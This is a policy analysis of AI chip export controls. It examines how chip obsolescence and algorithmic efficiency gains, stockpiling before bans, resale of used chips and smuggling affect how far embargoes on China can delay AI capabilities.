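Obsolescence helps achieve the relative aim. Suppose a country has 10% of the world's computing power. China has about that share of what has been installed since 2022, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If the country could get no more chips while the world total kept growing 2.5-fold a year, and 9% of its chips failed each year, its share would fall to 3.6% after one year and 0.5% after three. Chip failures contribute little to this decline, since the share after three years would still be only 0.6% if none failed.

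An absolute threshold doesn't change when other countries buy chips. After three years this country still has three-quarters of its chips, and they can do more because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Effective compute accounts for both changes. It is physical computing power multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a starting date. If each year a fraction d of the chips fails and efficiency improves by a factor of a, effective compute after t years is the starting amount times ((1 − d) × a)^t.

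If 9% of the chips wear out each year and efficiency grows at an illustrative threefold rate, effective compute grows by a factor of about 2.7 a year (0.91 × 3). After five years the owner has lost 38% of the chips, but the rest have about 150 times the effective compute of the original stock. An efficiency gain of 10% a year would offset the wear.

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model, took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 H100s would need four years to repeat the run. If the owner first waited two years while training efficiency tripled each year, only about 8,300 chips would still work, but the run would need a ninth of the computation and would take six and a half months. If efficiency improved only 1.6-fold a year, the run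 would still take almost two years after the wait, so waiting would save hardly any time. How long an embargo can delay its target therefore depends heavily on how fast efficiency improves.

### How fast algorithms are improving

Published estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely, partly because they measure different things. At the low end, Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds a gain of about 1.6-fold a year when training data and model size stay the same. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of running a model that achieves a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering has fallen 5- to 10-fold a year. The algorithmic gain is about threefold a year after limiting the comparison to open models, to reduce the effect of competition on prices, and dividing out the falling cost of hardware.

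*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a post from the AI safety research institute MIRI, gives an estimate at the high end, that the training compute needed to reach a given capability might fall 60-fold each year. For each level of capability, it looks at the models that reached that level with the least training compute so far and measures how quickly the requirement falls. According to a reply to the post, 60-fold is an overestimate, but threefold is too low for developers who are catching up with existing models.

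Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that better software makes training 10 times more efficient each year, counting all stages of training, with an 80% chance that the figure is between 2 and 50. The rate is hard to measure because developers often keep their training compute secret and few benchmarks stay useful long enough to show a long trend. Some calculations also assume that all companies have equally good software at any given time. According to Parker Whitfill, dropping that assumption could make the growth rate in one widely used estimate as much as nine times slower.

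Some estimates do agree. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts models that took different tests on a single scale, produces estimates that are higher than those in earlier work but broadly consistent with them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three figures, each implying that the computation needed for a given result halves every six to eight months. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because one figure concerns training compute, another comes from the price of running models, and the third is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

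For an owner with a fixed stock of chips, the most important dispute is over how much gains in algorithmic efficiency depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that most of the innovations it tested help equally at any scale, but together improve efficiency less than 10-fold. Two other changes account for most of the progress, and both help more as training runs get larger. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to the transformers behind today's language models. The other was a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of data used to train it.

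In experiments, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM in a run of 10^15 operations, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 operations gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold, or about 2.2-fold a year. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that the measured improvement would have been much smaller without growth in computing power. Someone who cannot get more chips might therefore gain less from new algorithms than past trends suggest.

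The evidence for this is suggestive but thin. The experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, so the paper had to extrapolate by a factor of 100,000. Epoch AI also notes that models improved in the year before its analysis without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. An invention that works best at large scale would still help the owner of a large old cluster, who would miss only the additional benefit of an even larger one.

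Developers can also get better data from other people's models through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of the computation used to train it. Chip controls alone therefore do not stop a country with old chips from benefiting from new chips elsewhere, as long as it can query or download the models trained on them.

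The table applies 9% yearly wear to the main estimates. It assumes that each rate would continue and apply to an owner with a fixed stock. That assumption is especially doubtful for the highest rates.

| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Yearly growth in effective compute | Time until effective compute is 100 times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, fixed data and model size | 1.6× | 1.5× | 12 years |
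| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, at 10^23 operations | 2.2× | 2.0× | 6.5 years |
| *The Price of Progress*, cost of running models | 3× | 2.7× | 4.6 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess for training | 10× | 9.1× | 2.1 years |
| MIRI, catching up with existing models | 60× | 55× | 1.2 years |

Even at the lowest rate of algorithmic progress, effective compute grows despite chips wearing out. That rate is disputed, so nobody can yet say whether an embargo would cause a delay of one year or more than ten.

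### Who benefits from better algorithms

Cheaper training helps both leaders and followers. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects. The "access effect" helps followers, because more people can afford a given level of performance as its cost falls. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled pictures, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The "performance effect" is that the same spending buys better performance, so whoever spends most usually reaches new capabilities first.

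Their model expresses performance as f_a(f_h(i)), where f_h turns an investment of i dollars into computation and f_a turns that computation into performance. Better hardware improves f_h, and better algorithms improve f_a. An owner who can no longer buy chips benefits only from further improvements in algorithms, so its capabilities keep growing while it falls further behind those who benefit from both.

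This assumes that the algorithms spread. Pilz and colleagues note that leading developers have become reluctant to publish their methods, so advances may reach others only through leaks, staff who change jobs, or independent discovery. The owner of old chips may be some way behind in software as well.

A lead in compute also matters more in some activities than in others. Handwritten-digit classifiers passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and since then even a huge advantage in compute has made little difference to that task. Where performance has a ceiling like this, followers eventually catch up. But in algorithmic trading, a small advantage in speed can be worth a lot, because one trader profits at another's expense.

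A lead can sometimes serve part of the absolute aim too, by protecting against dangerous uses. For example, a company with a stronger model might find and fix software flaws before people with weaker models can exploit them. Biology may be different. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker one. They suggest that governments use the time between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its spread to prepare defenses. For some capabilities, though, there may be no good defense to prepare, and controls may achieve only a delay.

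### What old chips do badly

Effective compute measures only operations. Memory, connections between chips, number formats and power also limit old hardware, especially when it runs AI agents, which carry out long tasks with many steps.

A language model answers a request in two stages. It first processes all the input together, and the speed of this stage is usually limited by how fast the chips do arithmetic. It then produces the output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chips have to read the model's weights and stored data about all earlier tokens from memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates that memory speed is the main limit in this second stage.

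Its example is Kimi K2.6, an open model with about a trillion weights. At 4 bits each, they take up 500 gigabytes. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of fast memory, which leaves 140 gigabytes after the model is loaded. The stored data for 8,000 tokens takes about 0.28 gigabytes, so an agent working with 128,000 tokens needs about 4.5 gigabytes. The remaining memory can hold 31 such agents, or about four per chip. A rack of 72 GB200 chips has 13,400 gigabytes of memory, enough for the model and about 2,900 agents, or 40 per chip. A GB200 does arithmetic only about two and a half times as fast as an H100 in the formats they share, but by this measure it can hold ten times as many agents.

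The fastest connections between H100s usually reach only the eight chips in one server, whereas those in a GB200 rack connect all 72. If a model is too large for one H100 server, the chips must exchange data over a slower network. The H100 also has no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic. It can store weights in that format to save space, but it must convert them to a longer format before multiplying them, so it doesn't gain the speed that newer chips do.

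Worldwide capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold, according to *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, by Epoch AI's Li. New chips therefore added 3.6 times the agent capacity of the stock at the start of the year, but only 1.6 times its computing power. Per unit of computing power, they had about 2.3 times the agent capacity of the chips already installed. Agent capacity is measured with the index from *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026), which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic.

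A fixed stock of chips loses its share of agent capacity faster than its share of computing power. Chips more than a year old still provide 38% of the world's computing power but only 22% of its agent capacity. This disadvantage is growing, since long agent tasks now make up most of the work that AI providers' chips do, according to Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) in *AgentX*. But agent tasks differ greatly in how much memory they need for a given amount of arithmetic, according to *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026), so an owner could give old chips the tasks that suit them best.

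The higher electricity cost of old chips is a serious problem for a company that competes on price, but less so for a government that badly wants a result. Based on Nvidia's figures for agents per megawatt, electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about 4 cents per agent-hour on the H200 and less than a fifth of a cent on the GB300. Four cents is still cheap if the agent does useful work. The number of megawatts available may be a tighter limit than the cost.

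These limits reduce how many copies of a model an owner can run and how fast they run, but do much less to reduce what each copy can do. Old chips are therefore a real constraint if the danger comes from large numbers of copies, such as millions of agents searching for software flaws at once, but much less of one if a single copy could do the damage.

Leading developers still find uses for existing hardware. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* quotes Anthropic's announcement that it would use all the capacity of Colossus 1, a data center that opened in 2024 and has more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. If a leading AI company wants such a cluster, a country with no alternative will too.

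### Trained models outlast the chips

A training run produces a file of weights, which does not wear out. A trillion weights at 4 bits each fit on a portable drive, and the owner can copy them to a new drive before the old one fails. Weights outlast the chips that trained them, as enriched uranium outlasts the centrifuges that produced it, but unlike uranium they can be copied at almost no cost.

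An owner therefore needs a large cluster only long enough to complete one training run. The example above used about 10,000 H100s for training, but eight can run a model as large as Kimi K2.6. If the cluster lost 9% of its chips each year, after five years it would still have enough for about 780 eight-chip servers. The model would no longer be competitive with the newest ones, but it would keep whatever dangerous abilities it had, and its owner could keep refining it or distill it into a smaller model that needed fewer chips.

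Anyone who downloads published weights can skip the training run. The Chinese company Z.ai, for example, has published the weights of GLM-5.3. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the model's cyber capabilities matched those of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 worked out how to exploit flaws in the Firefox browser from security fixes that had not yet reached users. It broke into six recent versions without human help, for about $1,000 each, using webpages that could read files on a visitor's computer. The researchers could not repeat this with Chrome.

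For comparison, $1,000 would rent a server of eight H100s for almost two days at the price customers were paying in mid-October. Controls on new chips can still limit how many such attacks people carry out at once, but they came too late to keep this capability from spreading.

### Would a global halt to new chips stop obsolescence?

A global halt would stop much of the obsolescence that comes from new hardware, because today's best chips would remain the best if nobody could buy the next generation. Owners of H100s would still have less capable hardware than owners of GB300s, but the gap would stop growing, apart from differences in wear and software.

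An embargo on one country shrinks its share of the world's computing power every year, while a global halt would keep that share roughly the same. A government that mainly wanted to stay ahead would keep its existing lead under a halt, but the lead would no longer grow as chips became obsolete. A government that wanted to delay a dangerous capability everywhere would have more reason to support the halt.

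A halt could delay new capabilities by years, but the length of the delay is uncertain. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If efficiency also triples each year, effective training compute grows 15-fold a year, and a capability that needs 1,000 times as much as today's largest run is about two and a half years away. If a halt froze the size of the largest runs and 9% of the chips failed each year, that capability would be almost seven years away. If efficiency instead grew 1.6-fold a year, the halt would lengthen the wait from about three years to 18.

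The halt to chip production might also slow algorithmic progress, since much of that apparent progress may come from larger training runs, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests. Developers could offset this for a while by using more of their existing chips for training and fewer for serving customers. A company that now spreads its chips across several projects could combine them for one run much larger than any before, without buying new chips. If the halt was meant to keep everyone below a threshold, it would therefore need separate limits on training.

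## How far can stockpiling before a ban offset later losses?

A country can reduce the effect of an embargo by stockpiling before it begins. Chinese companies have bought ahead of several American rules since 2022, and their purchases have covered gaps of a few months to about three years. Whether that was long enough has depended mostly on whether a domestic substitute or a change in American policy followed, and sometimes neither did.

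### Why buyers order early

Suppose a company has $1 billion to spend on chips. If it waits a year, the same money will buy about 49% more performance at the recent rate of improvement, or nothing if a ban comes first. If the probability of a ban is p, waiting gives the company on average 1.49 × (1 − p) times the performance it could buy today, so it should buy now if p is above 33%. If it could fall back on domestic chips with a third of the performance per dollar of today's foreign ones, the break-even probability would rise to 42%. A company that can use the chips immediately should buy at a lower probability of a ban, because it also gains a year of use.

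Buyers often get plenty of warning before a ban. The American plan to restrict high-bandwidth memory (HBM) leaked to the press in August 2024, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The Commerce Department did not announce the rule until December 2, and exporters had until December 31 to comply. CSIS criticizes the delay for giving up the element of surprise.

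A stock runs out sooner when the buyer's needs are growing. If a buyer holds m years' worth of purchases at today's rate, and its needs grow by a factor of g each year, the stock lasts ln(1 + m × ln g) / ln g years. If needs grow 2.5-fold a year, as fast as world sales of AI computing power, one year's supply at today's rate lasts eight and a half months, and a second year's supply adds only five more months.

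### High-Flyer's chips and DeepSeek

The best-known Chinese stock of AI chips predates any ban. High-Flyer, a hedge fund that used AI to trade, bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100s, then the leading AI chip. NSDPI (2025), a University of Virginia institute, puts the purchase in 2020 and SemiAnalysis in 2021, while CSIS cites a newspaper report that the fund had more than 10,000 by mid-2022. Only four other Chinese companies had that many at the time, all big technology firms. In October 2022 the United States stopped sales of the A100 to China.

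High-Flyer's founder, Liang Wenfeng, set up the AI lab DeepSeek in 2023, so the lab started with a cluster it could no longer have bought. Liang has said the lab had enough computing power for its research from the first day. But DeepSeek did not train V3, the large model it released in December 2024, on the A100s. It says it used H800s, a newer chip that Nvidia could legally sell in China for about a year. CSIS also cites an analysts' estimate, based on anonymous sources, that by early 2025 DeepSeek and High-Flyer had at least 50,000 newer Nvidia chips in addition to the 10,000 A100s.

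The early purchase therefore helped DeepSeek get started and gave its engineers experience with large clusters, but the lab still depended on later purchases. In July 2024 Liang told an interviewer that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". After DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, its service had outages and it had to stop accepting new users for a while. DeepSeek blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thinks it more likely that the company had too few chips to serve everyone.

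### A year of A800 and H800 sales

The October 2022 rule restricted chips that exceeded two thresholds, one for processing power and one for the speed of connections between chips. Nvidia got under the connection threshold by blowing fuses on finished A100s, which slowed their connections but not their arithmetic, and sold them as the A800. The H800 was a similar version of the H100. American officials had expected such a redesign to take years. Former officials told CSIS that the government knew by December 2022 that the rule would not work as intended, but the government did not block the two chips until October 2023.

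Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion in sales to China that year, though the figure includes some chips with little use in AI. In August 2023, when buyers were already worried about a new rule, Data Center Dynamics relayed a report that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia chips. About $1 billion was for delivery in 2023, including some 100,000 A800s, and the other $4 billion was for 2024. By 2024 Nvidia could no longer legally deliver A800s or H800s, so only the chips that arrived before October 2023 added to the buyers' stocks.

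Tencent has described its own supply to investors several times since:

- In November 2023 its president, Martin Lau, said that it had enough H800s for at least a couple more generations of its AI model, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tencent Stockpiled Nvidia AI Chips for ‘a Couple of Generations’* (2023).
- In May 2025 the company said that its earlier purchases of high-end chips would last "for a few more generations", as reported in KrASIA's *Tencent says chip stockpile can power AI training for “generations”*.
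- In November 2025 Lau told analysts that Tencent had enough chips for internal use, but that the shortage was holding back its business of renting computing power to others.
- In November 2026 Lau said that the next model might take longer because less advanced computing power was available, whether Tencent built data centers or rented them abroad, according to 郑 (2026), in *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值，已通过国内供应链增加算力*.

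Tencent therefore went about three years after the H800 ban before it told investors that a model might be late. It also ordered other Nvidia chips during that time, so the H800s were only part of the reason. Tencent had good reason to reassure its investors, so its statements may have understated any shortage.

### The rush for H20s

After the October 2023 rule, Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip for the Chinese market. By early 2025 Chinese companies expected the United States to restrict the H20 too. KrASIA reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent asked Nvidia for about a million H20s, roughly a year's supply, ideally by the end of May. The orders were worth more than $12 billion. In April the Trump administration began requiring a license for the chip, which stopped shipments.

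Reports conflict on how many chips arrived before the ban. KrASIA's sources say deliveries fell short of a million, and that Nvidia had shipped several billion dollars' worth. Asia Times reports that at least a million chips reached Chinese customers, and that several analysts expected the stock to last about a year.

The difference mattered little in the end. The administration lifted the ban after three months, according to Becher in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, so even half a year's supply would have outlasted it. A buyer who doubts that a rule will last can stockpile less than one who expects it to be permanent, and American policy on chip sales to China has changed often enough to justify some doubt.

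### Huawei's memory and dies

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, stockpiled parts. Its Ascend 910C combines two dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, with eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). At the end of 2024, China could not make enough of either part.

The dies came from TSMC. The United States had cut Huawei off from TSMC's advanced factories in 2020, but shell companies ordered dies on its behalf, in violation of American export controls. Government officials told CSIS that Huawei had received more than 2 million. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, estimate more than 2.9 million. Each 910C uses two dies, so 2 million would be enough for a million chips. Industry sources said that only three-quarters of the chips survived assembly, which would leave about 750,000. In January 2025 the United States added a rule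 meant to prevent such orders.

Huawei could buy much of its memory legally. Patel and colleagues estimate that Chinese companies acquired 13 million HBM stacks, and that Samsung alone sent 7 million in the month between the December 2024 rule's announcement and its compliance deadline. If none went to waste, those 7 million would be enough for 875,000 910Cs, more than all the AI chips Huawei made in 2025.

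These are analysts' estimates, and neither Huawei nor Samsung has confirmed them. The research firm TechInsights took apart several 910Cs and found TSMC dies and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). This is physical evidence that the parts reached Huawei, but not of how many.

To model how fast the memory ran down, Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million, and lost a fifth of the stacks it used in assembly. By the end of 2025, Huawei had made about 300,000 of the older 910Bs, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs, with eight each. Those chips would have taken 7.6 million stacks, including assembly losses, and left 2.8 million, enough for another 280,000 910Cs. Epoch AI expects the stock to run out in 2026.

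Both stocks were supposed to last until Chinese factories could take over, and the dies came much closer to lasting that long. Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out by about June 2026, but they expected SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, to have enough capacity by the end of 2025. SMIC's process is less advanced, and Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, uses smaller dies, probably because smaller dies are less likely to have defects.

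Chinese memory was not ready in time. CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, planned to start producing HBM3E, a recent type of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), although only 20% to 30% of its output worked (Hess 2026, *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*). Downing reported on November 25 that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume (Downing 2026, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*). CXMT had stockpiled years' worth of chipmaking tools in 2024, but producing memory with them takes time.

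Huawei has partly worked around the gap by designing chips that use slower memory, which Chinese factories can already supply. Epoch AI estimates that these will make up half of the 1.5 million AI chips Huawei produces in 2026. They are meant for the first stage of answering a request, which depends less on memory speed. Another 430,000 will be 910Cs that rely on the stockpile, including about 150,000 that Huawei can make only because smuggled memory spared part of the stock in 2025. Only 240,000 will use Chinese HBM, and even that may be too high given Downing's report. Huawei's 2026 output would provide less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's. With Chinese HBM alone, that figure could stay around 1% through 2028.

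Prices also reflect the shortage. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relays a Shenzhen broker's account that the price of one unit of HBM3E rose from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in the year to November. Huawei has asked some customers to find their own memory. Its Ascend 950DT now costs more than $37,000, up 20% to 50% in two months, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Epoch AI had assumed a price of $20,000, at which Nvidia's B300 offers 3.4 times as much performance per dollar as the 950DT. At the higher price, the B300 offers more than six times as much.

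### Beijing limits the next stockpile

The January 2026 rule gave Chinese companies another chance to stock up, this time on H200s, but they got few at first. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of American export controls, told Congress there had been "minimal exports" to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Stanciuc's *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (2026) reports that Kessler also pressed staff to approve sales, sometimes over other agencies' objections.

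By then the Chinese government was more cautious than the American one. In September 2025 it told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to cancel their orders for another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025). In August 2026 it began letting in H200s case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that American licenses were thought to allow each company up to 100,000 H200s, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

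A large stock of Nvidia chips helps a Chinese AI company but takes customers from Huawei and its suppliers. Beijing can more easily reject Nvidia's chips if domestic ones can handle part of the work. Lau said in November that domestic chips were good enough for running Tencent's models, though training would suffer.

The table compares what each stock achieved and how firm the evidence for its size is.

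| Stock | Size and type of evidence | Supply cut off | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-Flyer's A100s | About 10,000 (reported) | October 2022 | Gave DeepSeek its start in 2023, but it trained V3 on newer chips |
| Tencent's H800s | Enough for "a couple" of model generations (company statement) | October 2023 | Tencent warned of a possible delay after three years, having also bought other chips |
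| H20s | Up to a million or more (conflicting reports) | April 2025 | The United States allowed sales again after three months |
| TSMC dies | More than 2 million (unnamed officials) or 2.9 million (analysts' estimate) | January 2025 | Lasted roughly until SMIC could take over (forecast) |
| Foreign HBM | 13 million stacks (analysts' estimate) | December 2024 | Expected to run out in 2026, before Chinese HBM was available in volume |

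### Storing chips and storing uranium

HEU loses little in storage. It would do no work in the meantime anyway, and nobody will invent a kind that makes it outdated.

An unused chip hardly wears out either, since heat and use cause most of the damage. But if performance per dollar keeps growing 49% a year, a chip stored for two years will offer only 45% as much performance per dollar of its original price as a new one, and after four years only 20%. The owner also loses the work the chip could have done when it was newest.

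Renting out the roughly 600,000 H200s held up in Hong Kong could have brought in almost $40 million a day before costs, even at the H100's October rental rate of $2.74 an hour.

Keeping chips only as spares rarely makes sense. Suppose 8% of working chips fail each year, the high end of the range for well-cooled chips, and an owner wants to keep 100 running for five years. The owner would need about 42 spares. Running all 142 from the start would instead yield about 16% more work over the five years and still leave 94 working at the end. An owner stockpiling before a ban would therefore usually do better to build a data center early and run all the chips in it. Spares make more sense for an owner without enough power to run everything at once.

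Parts are more like HEU, because a factory uses each memory stack or die only once and loses nothing by storing it until then. But they can still become outdated. According to Epoch AI, most of Huawei's stored memory is an older type that does not fit the Ascend 950DT, so Huawei has to keep making 910Cs to use it. This may not hurt much in a shortage. TrendForce reports that the price of a 910C board rose from about 90,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to more than 110,000 later in the year, even though newer chips had come out.

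Buying early can also mean paying too much. Lau expects equipment to be much cheaper in 2028, which would normally be a reason to wait. But Tencent's capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 was more than six times that of a year earlier, and 郑 reports that the company expects cash spending to stay near its peak through 2027. Lau says Tencent is spending now because it needs the data centers to launch its AI business.

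### When one purchase is enough

Chips bought before a ban can supply a whole project if it needs fewer chip-hours than they can deliver before they fail. By DeepSeek's account, the final training run for V3 took 2.788 million hours on H800 chips. A cluster of 2,000 could finish that in 58 days, and one of 10,000 in less than 12, if the work divided perfectly among the chips. The figure leaves out hundreds of earlier experiments, but even if the whole project took 20 times as much computation, 10,000 H800s could complete it in under eight months. Most of them would work for years after that, so a ban imposed the day after delivery would not have stopped the project.

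A company that wants to stay among the leaders needs to keep buying chips. If the largest training runs keep growing about fivefold a year, a cluster that can complete this year's largest run in two months would need ten months for next year's and more than four years for the one after that. So "a couple of generations" may be a shorter time than it sounds.

Serving customers also takes more chips as the number of users grows. Tencent put its own needs ahead of its cloud customers because it had too few chips to serve everyone, and CSIS attributes DeepSeek's outages to the same problem. A secret weapons project would have few users and might need to train only one model. Stockpiling is therefore more useful for this kind of limited, dangerous project, which governments may most want to prevent, than for a commercial AI industry. For such a project, the size of a single delivery matters more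 than the number of chips that arrive each year. One Chinese company may reportedly buy 100,000 H200s, ten times as many chips as High-Flyer had when it founded DeepSeek, and each H200 is much more powerful than those chips.

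## How do second-hand and smuggled chips weaken supply control?

A country that did not stockpile chips before an embargo can still seek chips that others have already bought. Large companies replace their AI chips after a few years, usually while the chips still work, and brokers can resell them. Smugglers can also divert new chips soon after the first sale. So far, more chips appear to have reached embargoed countries through diversion than through resale, but the supply of used chips will grow as companies replace what they bought in the boom that began in 2023.

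### After the first owner

When newer chips arrive, a cloud company usually moves its old ones to lighter work before it considers selling them. Owners who sell may go through a broker, who buys servers in bulk, tests them and looks for a buyer at home or abroad, such as a smaller cloud company, a university or another broker. Faulty chips go to a repair shop, or to a scrap dealer who strips them for parts and metal.

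Rents largely determine how many chips reach brokers. When rents are high, as they were in late 2026, owners keep more of their old chips and ask high prices for the rest. If a glut pushed rents down toward the cost of electricity, owners would sell more chips and ask less for them. Operators with limited power may sell working chips even when chips are scarce, to free electricity for newer ones.

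### How large the used supply could become

Most of these sales are private, and good figures for 2025 and 2026 are scarce. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) found 132 listings for export-controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Listings that stated the seller's stock averaged about 1,200 GPUs for servers and 400 for separate cards, which implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS considers the data patchy and probably unreliable. Two sellers may have advertised the same chips, and the total doesn't separate used chips from new ones.

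Past sales are a better guide to the future supply of used chips. If sales of computing power grow by a factor of g each year and owners replace their chips after T years, the computing power they replace in a year is g^(−T) times that year's sales. Epoch AI puts recent growth at about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, with replacement after four years, the computing power of used chips would equal less than 3% of new sales. At 1.5-fold growth it would equal 20%, and if sales had been flat for four years, owners would be replacing as much computing power as they bought.

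Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents (each the computing power of one H100 chip) into China by the end of 2025. That was roughly 3% of the world's stock, which implies a stock of around 20 million. If owners sold only a tenth of that stock over the following few years, 2 million H100-equivalents would change hands, three times as many as smugglers had brought into China.

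### A used chip needs the same license as a new one

American export rules depend on what a chip can do, where it is going and who will use it, not on how old it is. Nvidia's A100 had been on sale for more than two years when the United States banned its export to China in 2022. Its total processing performance (TPP) is 4,992, just above the main threshold of 4,800 that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set in October 2023. The B200's TPP is about 36,000, roughly seven times as much. A cloud company that no longer wants its A100s still needs a license to sell them to China.

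A sale between two companies in the United States is not an export, but the buyer may then send the chips abroad. A CBS News investigation found that some American companies with Chinese owners had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026).

The rule of November 2026 makes such onward sales harder. Morrison Foerster explains that the license requirement for Malaysia and four other countries also covers transfers within each country, so two Malaysian companies may need American permission to trade a used server that never leaves Malaysia. The rule also limits data centers that serve Chinese companies to the equivalent of about 2,400 A100s, and this limit applies even if the chips' current holder had no part in the original purchase. Operators cannot avoid it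 by dividing the chips among several sites that work as one, because the rule counts such sites together.

But the data center limit applies only if the seller knows how the buyer will use the chips. Nvidia can investigate a customer that orders 10,000 new chips. A company selling old servers may know only the broker, and the broker may know only another broker. CNAS suggests that BIS require a notice whenever a controlled chip leaves the country, moves between foreign countries or changes owner. This would give officials a record of resales, but only of those that sellers reported.

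### Should the thresholds rise?

If regulators leave a performance threshold unchanged, it eventually covers ordinary chips as well as the best ones, and BIS has limited means to police them. CNAS put BIS's yearly budget for export enforcement at $55 million, less than half the likely profits from three reported smuggling cases. Raising the threshold would let officials spend less time on A100s and more on B300s. It would also let owners sell old chips openly, which would take customers from smugglers and perhaps from Huawei. If the aim is to stay ahead of China, allowing sales of a chip with a seventh of a B200's performance looks like a small concession.

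The concession looks larger once a buyer has many older chips, because a threshold applies to each chip while the danger usually comes from total compute. In raw arithmetic, 72,000 A100s match 10,000 B200s, although they need far more electricity and the connections between them are slower.

Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold. Suppose training efficiency triples each year, an illustrative rate within the range of published estimates. Regulators would have to cut the threshold by two-thirds every year to keep what a buyer could train on one unlicensed chip constant. Starting at 4,800 TPP, the threshold would fall to 178 after three years, which ordinary gaming cards exceed. Nobody could enforce such cuts for long, so a government worried about an absolute level of capability cannot rely on a per-chip threshold alone, whether it raises or lowers that threshold.

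Raising the threshold affects the existing stock of chips as well as the flow of new ones. Officials can watch the first shipments of a newly permitted product and change their minds, but releasing an old generation makes every used chip of that type in the world legal to sell at once, and they cannot recall those already shipped.

A cap on quantity could limit this risk. The January 2026 rule already caps shipments to China and Macau, and the H100 is slow enough to qualify for the easier license review that comes with the cap. But the rule's conditions suit a manufacturer with new stock better than a broker with 50 old servers in Singapore, who would have to get them tested by a laboratory in the United States. A cap tied to new shipments also makes little sense for a chip no longer in production. If governments want to release old chips gradually, they will need a separate quota for used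 ones.

### How many chips have smugglers brought to China?

Smuggling grew quickly after the first controls. In October 2023, CNAS (2023) guessed that hundreds, or at most a few thousand, controlled chips would reach China illegally that year. By June 2025, it estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand had arrived in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips made up about 10% of the training compute China acquired that year, with a range of 1% to 40%.

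CNAS extrapolated from known cases using a model with two types of smuggler. One buys small lots from resellers, and the other places large orders as a cloud company and forwards some of the chips. CNAS ran the model many times, drawing each uncertain number at random from a plausible range, and used the spread of results as its estimate.

Epoch AI estimated the same quantity in two ways. The first starts with public allegations of diverted or missing chips in 2024 and 2025, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI discounts this total because some allegations may be wrong and some chips may never have reached China, then scales it up to account for undetected smuggling. Its central assumption, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that investigators and journalists detect a quarter of smuggling, with a range from 10% to 80%. The result is about 530,000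 H100-equivalents.

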